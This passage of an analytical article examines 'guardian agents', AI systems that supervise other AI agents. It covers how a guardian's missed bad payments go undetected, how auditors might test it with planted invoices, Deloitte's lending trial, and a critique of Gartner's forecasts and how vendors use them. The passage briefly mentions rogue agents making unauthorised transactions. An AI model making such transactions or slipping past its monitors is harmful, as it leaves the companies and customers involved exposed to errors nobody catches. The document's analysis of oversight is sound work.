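Metagovernance therefore gives some of the work back to people and fixed rules. This is consistent with Litan's argument that people cannot check every action, because supervising one guardian can take far less time than supervising thousands of payments.

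Bad payments that the guardian misses are hard to find because they produce no alert. In the invented example, the guardian lets through about 1,971 actions a day, including an average of one bad action every two days. An auditor who checked 100 of them at random every day would spend 50 minutes a day and find a bad one about once every 39 days. It would be quicker to plant known bad invoices among the real ones, with the actual payments disabled, and count how many the guardian stops, though this measures only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

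Responsibility can also become less clear. If a bad payment gets past a guardian, OneReach.ai says, the law has not settled whether the fault lies with the agent's supplier, the guardian's supplier, or the company's own engineers who connected the two. It also argues that agents with narrow permissions and built-in records need less supervision. OneReach.ai sells a platform that it promotes on those grounds, but the advice is consistent with the lesson of PocketOS and with Plummer's concession that guardian agents are no "silver bullet".

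### Evidence from early use

Gartner said in the Market Guide that deployments were "mainly prototypes or pilots", though some advanced organisations already used early versions to supervise agents. Evidence from long-term use at scale was therefore scarce in early 2026.

*Taking a first step*, by the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte, describes the firm's test of guardian agents in what it calls real lending operations. Deloitte used all three of Gartner's 2025 types throughout the process, from identifying what a request was about to the final compliance check.

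For each guardian, the designers had to decide which output it would supervise, such as a loan payoff figure or an email summary. They then chose the criteria, including completeness, compliance and whether the AI had made something up. Finally, they set the response, which could be a correction or a referral to a person, depending on the problem's severity and potential effect on the business. This is more practical than Gartner's general definitions because it ties each guardian to a specific task and consequence.

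In its summary, Deloitte does not report how many errors the guardian agents caught, how many false alarms they raised, or how they compared with fixed rules or human reviewers. The trial therefore shows that a firm can fit guardian agents into a lending process, but not whether they make lending safer.

Deloitte also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it advises companies on adopting AI. But it openly acknowledges the shortage of skilled developers, the complexity of connecting guardians to existing systems, the inflated expectations vendors have created, and the continuing need to supervise the guardians themselves.

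## What Gartner forecast and how far the forecasts can be trusted

Gartner has published forecasts about guardian agents since October 2024, when it introduced the name. Two come from its annual list of predictions that month, and another opens its press release of June 2025. The rest come from the February 2026 Market Guide by Litan, Plummer and their colleagues. IT Brew reported the guide's forecasts on spending and on existing security systems. The security company Silverfort quotes its forecast on unauthorised transactions on the page where it offers the guide.

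| Date | Forecast | Target year | Who is quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 40% of CIOs "will demand" that guardian agents be available | 2028 | Plummer |
| October 2024 | 25% of enterprise breaches "will be traced back to AI agent abuse" by outsiders or malicious insiders | 2028 | Plummer |
| June 2025 | Guardian agent technologies "will account for at least 10 to 15% of agentic AI markets" | 2030 | Litan, on the need for guardian agents but not on the figure |
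| February 2026 | Guardian agents will take 5–7% of companies' agentic AI spending, up from less than 1% | 2028 | Litan, on how companies should prepare |
| February 2026 | Over 70% of companies will no longer need about half of the existing security systems that protect agent activity | 2029 | Litan, on the disruption to security vendors |
| February 2026 | Internal policy violations, not malicious attacks, will cause "at least 80% of unauthorized AI agent transactions" | Through 2028 | Nobody |

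Gartner claims less in some of these forecasts than a quick reading suggests. A CIO who demands that guardian agents be available may not have bought one. A company may also keep paying for a security product it no longer needs, perhaps because its contract has years to run.

The forecasts about breaches and unauthorised transactions could both come true, even though the first concerns malicious people and the second attributes most of the transactions to other causes. An unauthorised transaction can be as small as an agent pasting a customer's address into the wrong message. If agents made 1,000 unauthorised transactions in a year and attackers caused 50 of them, the 80% forecast would hold easily, yet those 50 might include every serious breach. Gartner predicts that rogue agents and careless staff will cause more incidents than attackers, but it doesn't predict that they will cause more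 damage.

### An apparent cut in the forecast for 2030

The unsigned wiki's summary, *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, also lists the guide's forecast that by 2030 guardian agents will make up at least 6% of the agentic AI market, worth over $3 billion a year. Eight months earlier, Gartner had forecast at least 10 to 15% for the same year.

The 6% figure is unconfirmed. AgilePoint, which promotes the guide by Litan and Plummer, advertises a market of more than $3 billion by 2030 but gives no percentage. AgilePoint and the wiki also list different document numbers for the guide, which is a small reason to be careful with the wiki's details.

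The dollar figure fits a share of 6%. According to the wiki, the guide cites an estimate by the research firm MarketsandMarkets that the AI agent market will reach $52.62 billion by 2030. Six per cent of that is about $3.2 billion, while 10 to 15% would be $5.3 billion to $7.9 billion. Gartner therefore probably lowered its forecast, if it measured both shares against a similar market. Strictly, though, both shares are minimums, so a share of 12% in 2030 would satisfy both.

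The narrower 2026 definition may explain some of the difference, because fewer qualifying products should mean a smaller share. But the guide still has a category for tools that check AI-written content, and Gartner has not said publicly how much of the original 10 to 15% those tools made up. Gartner may also now expect cloud providers to include supervision in the price of their platforms.

The better-attested forecast of 5–7% by 2028 does not show whether the 6% figure is right. The share could double in the two years after 2028, or it could barely grow, as the 6% figure implies.

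AgilePoint also says the guardian agent market is growing by 46% a year. The wiki gives almost the same rate, 46.3%, for the whole AI agent market, so AgilePoint may have attached it to the wrong market. At that rate, an agent market of $52.62 billion in 2030 would be worth about $11.5 billion in 2026. Guardian agents, at under 1% of spending, would be worth less than $115 million in 2026. They would have to grow by about 129% a year to reach $3.2 billion by 2030. At 46%, they would reach only about $530 million.

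### What counts as the agentic AI market

Gartner's own estimates of agentic AI spending are far larger than the one cited in the guide. Software Strategies Blog (2026) reproduces Gartner figures from December 2025 that put it at $371 billion in 2027 and $752.7 billion in 2029. An undated post on Software Strategies Blog gives a Gartner forecast of $219.9 billion in 2030 for "AI agents and assistants", a category the firm had just created. The larger totals presumably include ordinary business software that has agents built in. The same percentage therefore produces very different amounts of money:

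| Base market | Size | 6% share | 10% share | 15% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarketsandMarkets, AI agents, 2030 | $52.62 billion | $3.2 billion | $5.3 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Gartner, AI agents and assistants, 2030 | $219.9 billion | $13.2 billion | $22.0 billion | $33.0 billion |
| Gartner, agentic AI, 2029 | $752.7 billion | $45.2 billion | $75.3 billion | $112.9 billion |

A forecast from August 2026 helps to narrow the range. Gartner (2026) expects the market for securing AI to grow from $2.8 billion in 2026 to almost $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. Gartner also expects companies to spend $371 billion on agentic AI in 2027. If they spent 5–7% of that on guardian agents, the total would be $19 billion to $26 billion, at least twice what Gartner expects the whole market for securing AI to be worth in 2028.

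The smaller base gives a more sensible result. MarketsandMarkets' figures imply an agent market of about $24.6 billion in 2028, and 5–7% of that is $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, roughly a fifth of the market for securing AI. The Market Guide's percentages are believable only as shares of a narrowly defined agent market. Applying them to Gartner's headline figures for agentic AI would overestimate spending on guardian agents many times over.

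Gartner's August forecast does not list guardian agents separately. Its named segments are application security, control of how staff use AI, governance platforms and gateways. Guardian products could fall into any of them. The "Other" category accounts for 48% of the 2027 total.

The labels are also easy to confuse. In January, Gartner (2026) forecast spending of $51.3 billion on "AI cybersecurity" in 2026, about 18 times its figure for "securing AI" in the same year. "AI cybersecurity" is the broader category and probably includes security products that use AI as well as products that protect it.

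### The polls and surveys

Gartner did not explain in its June 2025 release how it arrived at 10 to 15%. The only survey evidence in the release is the poll from the May webinar. Of the 147 people who answered, 28% had deployed agents, including the 4%, or about six people, who had more than a dozen. Another 50% were researching or experimenting with agents, and 17% planned to deploy them by the end of 2026. On another question, 52% of 125 respondents said their agents worked, or would work once deployed, mainly on internal administration such as IT, HR and accounting, and 23% chose customer-facing work.

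People who attend a webinar on guardian agents are unlikely to be typical. Gartner had promoted the session as explaining why guardian agents were necessary, which would attract CIOs who already had agents or expected to have them soon. The sample could also be biased in the opposite direction, since a company with hundreds of agents may have its own specialists and not need a free introduction. ITPro's *Enterprises are worried about agentic AI security risks* reported the percentages without mentioning the webinar or the number of respondents, so its readers could not take either into account.

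Even a perfect survey of adoption would not establish a market share for guardian agents, because the share depends on prices and bundling, which the published poll results don't cover. Suppose a company spends $100,000 of its $1 million agentic AI budget on guardian agents, a share of 10%. If it doubles the budget to buy more agents and the same guardians can supervise them all, the share falls to 5%. If its cloud provider then includes a guardian in the price of the platform, the measured share may fall to zero even though supervision continues.

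The adoption figures can be checked against a larger survey. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 2,501 CIOs and technology executives from public and private organisations in all regions, and 64% planned to deploy agentic AI within 24 months. According to the wiki, the Market Guide also reports from this survey that 17% had already deployed AI agents and 42% planned to within 12 months. The text of Gartner's announcement confirms the survey's size but not these percentages.

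If the 17% is right, the webinar audience was well ahead of CIOs in general. The wording of the question also matters. In the same two months, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders at organisations with at least 250 employees and found that 75% were piloting or deploying some form of AI agent, or had already done so. The webinar figure is similar, at 78%, when it includes people who were experimenting with agents as well as those who had deployed them.

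A year later, 37% of respondents had deployed agents and another 34% planned to within 12 months, according to Gartner's *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026). Gartner comments that this would effectively double the deployment rate, but the previous year's plans are a reason for caution. If 17% had agents in 2025 and 42% were about to deploy them, 59% should have had them by 2026. Only 37% did, so fewer than half of those plans were carried out, assuming that the wiki's figures are right and the two samples are comparable. If the same share of the new plans is carried out, adoption will reach about 53% in 2027 rather than the planned 71%.

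Two weeks after the guardian agent release, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Cancelled projects would not need guardian agents, so the cancellations would reduce spending on them, though not necessarily their share of the market.

In April 2026, by contrast, Gartner (2026) predicted that the average Fortune 500 company would have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025, a more than ten-thousandfold increase. Both predictions could be right if large projects fail while employees set up thousands of small assistants. Many of those assistants might only read and summarise documents, in which case companies would have little reason to pay much to supervise them.

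### How vendors use the forecasts

AgilePoint is one of several listed vendors that distribute the guide. Bigeye offers it through a download page with a form, *Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026), and Cato Networks offers it on its own page, *Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026). Orchid Security accepts requests for it through *2026 Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026). Gartner promises in its *Reprint Focused Guidelines* that every company that licenses a report will have an equal opportunity for "lead collection", which means gathering the contact details of potential customers.

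The guidelines also require vendors to print Gartner's disclaimer, avoid any suggestion that Gartner endorses them, and quote forecasts only in full and as close to word for word as possible. Vendors are looser in practice. AgilePoint shortens the forecast about unauthorised transactions to 80% due to "internal policy failures", omitting "at least". The day after the guide appeared, NeuralTrust (2026) quoted its chief executive on "being recognized as leaders by Gartner", although a Market Guide does not rank vendors. Elsewhere in the same announcement, NeuralTrust correctly calls itself a representative vendor.

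A forecast that circulates in this way can help create the market it predicts. A vendor might cite it to persuade a CIO that other companies will soon buy guardian agents, and the CIO might then add them to next year's budget. Some of the growth may also come from relabelling. If a firm sold a gateway as "AI security" in 2025 and sells it as a guardian agent in 2026, the guardian agent market grows without anyone buying anything new. The name has already spread beyond specialist vendors. In October 2026, MediaPost's *Microsoft Builds Controls For 'Insider' Agents To Reduce Risks* (2026) reported that Microsoft was building a tool called "Guardian Agents" to monitor AI systems inside a company's network.

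None of this is evidence that Gartner chose its figures to please vendors. Its prediction about cancelled projects was unwelcome to companies selling agents, as a cut from 10–15% to 6% would have been to those selling guardian agents. But vendors do get a chance to respond to criticism. Gartner's *Corrections 2026* (2026) records that on 2 June the firm withdrew a day-old report arguing that ServiceNow's AI Control Tower would not end the uncontrolled spread of agents. Gartner republished it on 15 June after "additional review from the vendor". The report kept its critical title, and Gartner did not say whether its contents had changed. ServiceNow is also one of the vendors in the guardian agent guide.

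A shared category helps buyers compare products even if the forecasts are wrong. Before the guide, a company looking to supervise its agents would have found identity products, gateways, content checkers and monitoring tools, each described in its maker's own terms. The company can now ask each supplier which of the three required capabilities its product has. The wiki's author adopts Gartner's vocabulary because security teams and purchasing departments already use it, and says that doing so does not mean endorsing Gartner's analysis.

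### Which forecasts an outsider could check

The forecast that 40% of CIOs will demand guardian agents is fairly easy to test by surveying a representative sample of CIOs in 2028, once "demand" is defined. Published investigations of breaches would give only a partial test of the 25% forecast, because many companies never publish the cause of a breach and investigators might disagree about when an agent was responsible.

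The market shares are much harder to check. An outsider would need Gartner's list of qualifying products, its definition of the agentic AI market, and a rule for how much of a platform's price to count when the platform includes a guardian agent. Buyers may not know what they spend either. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 respondents in early 2026 and found that roughly 11% of organisations did not know what the respondent's department had spent on AI the year before. Even among those that did know, some probably do not record guardian agents as a separate item.

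Nobody outside the companies involved could verify the forecast about unauthorised transactions, because the evidence is in their private logs. Even the companies can count only the unauthorised transactions they detect.

The prediction that companies will be able to drop half of their existing systems has a different problem, which is that the suppliers of those systems may add guardian agents to them. Litan told IT Brew that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Check Point were buying AI security firms that were moving into guardian agents. If a supplier adds a start-up's technology to its existing product, Gartner could count that as replacing the old system or as keeping it.

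According to the wiki, the guide also predicts that by 2027, more than 70% of the firms that manage AI agents' identities will consider how sensitive data is when granting an agent access. This prediction falls due sooner, and outsiders could test it by reading the firms' product documentation.
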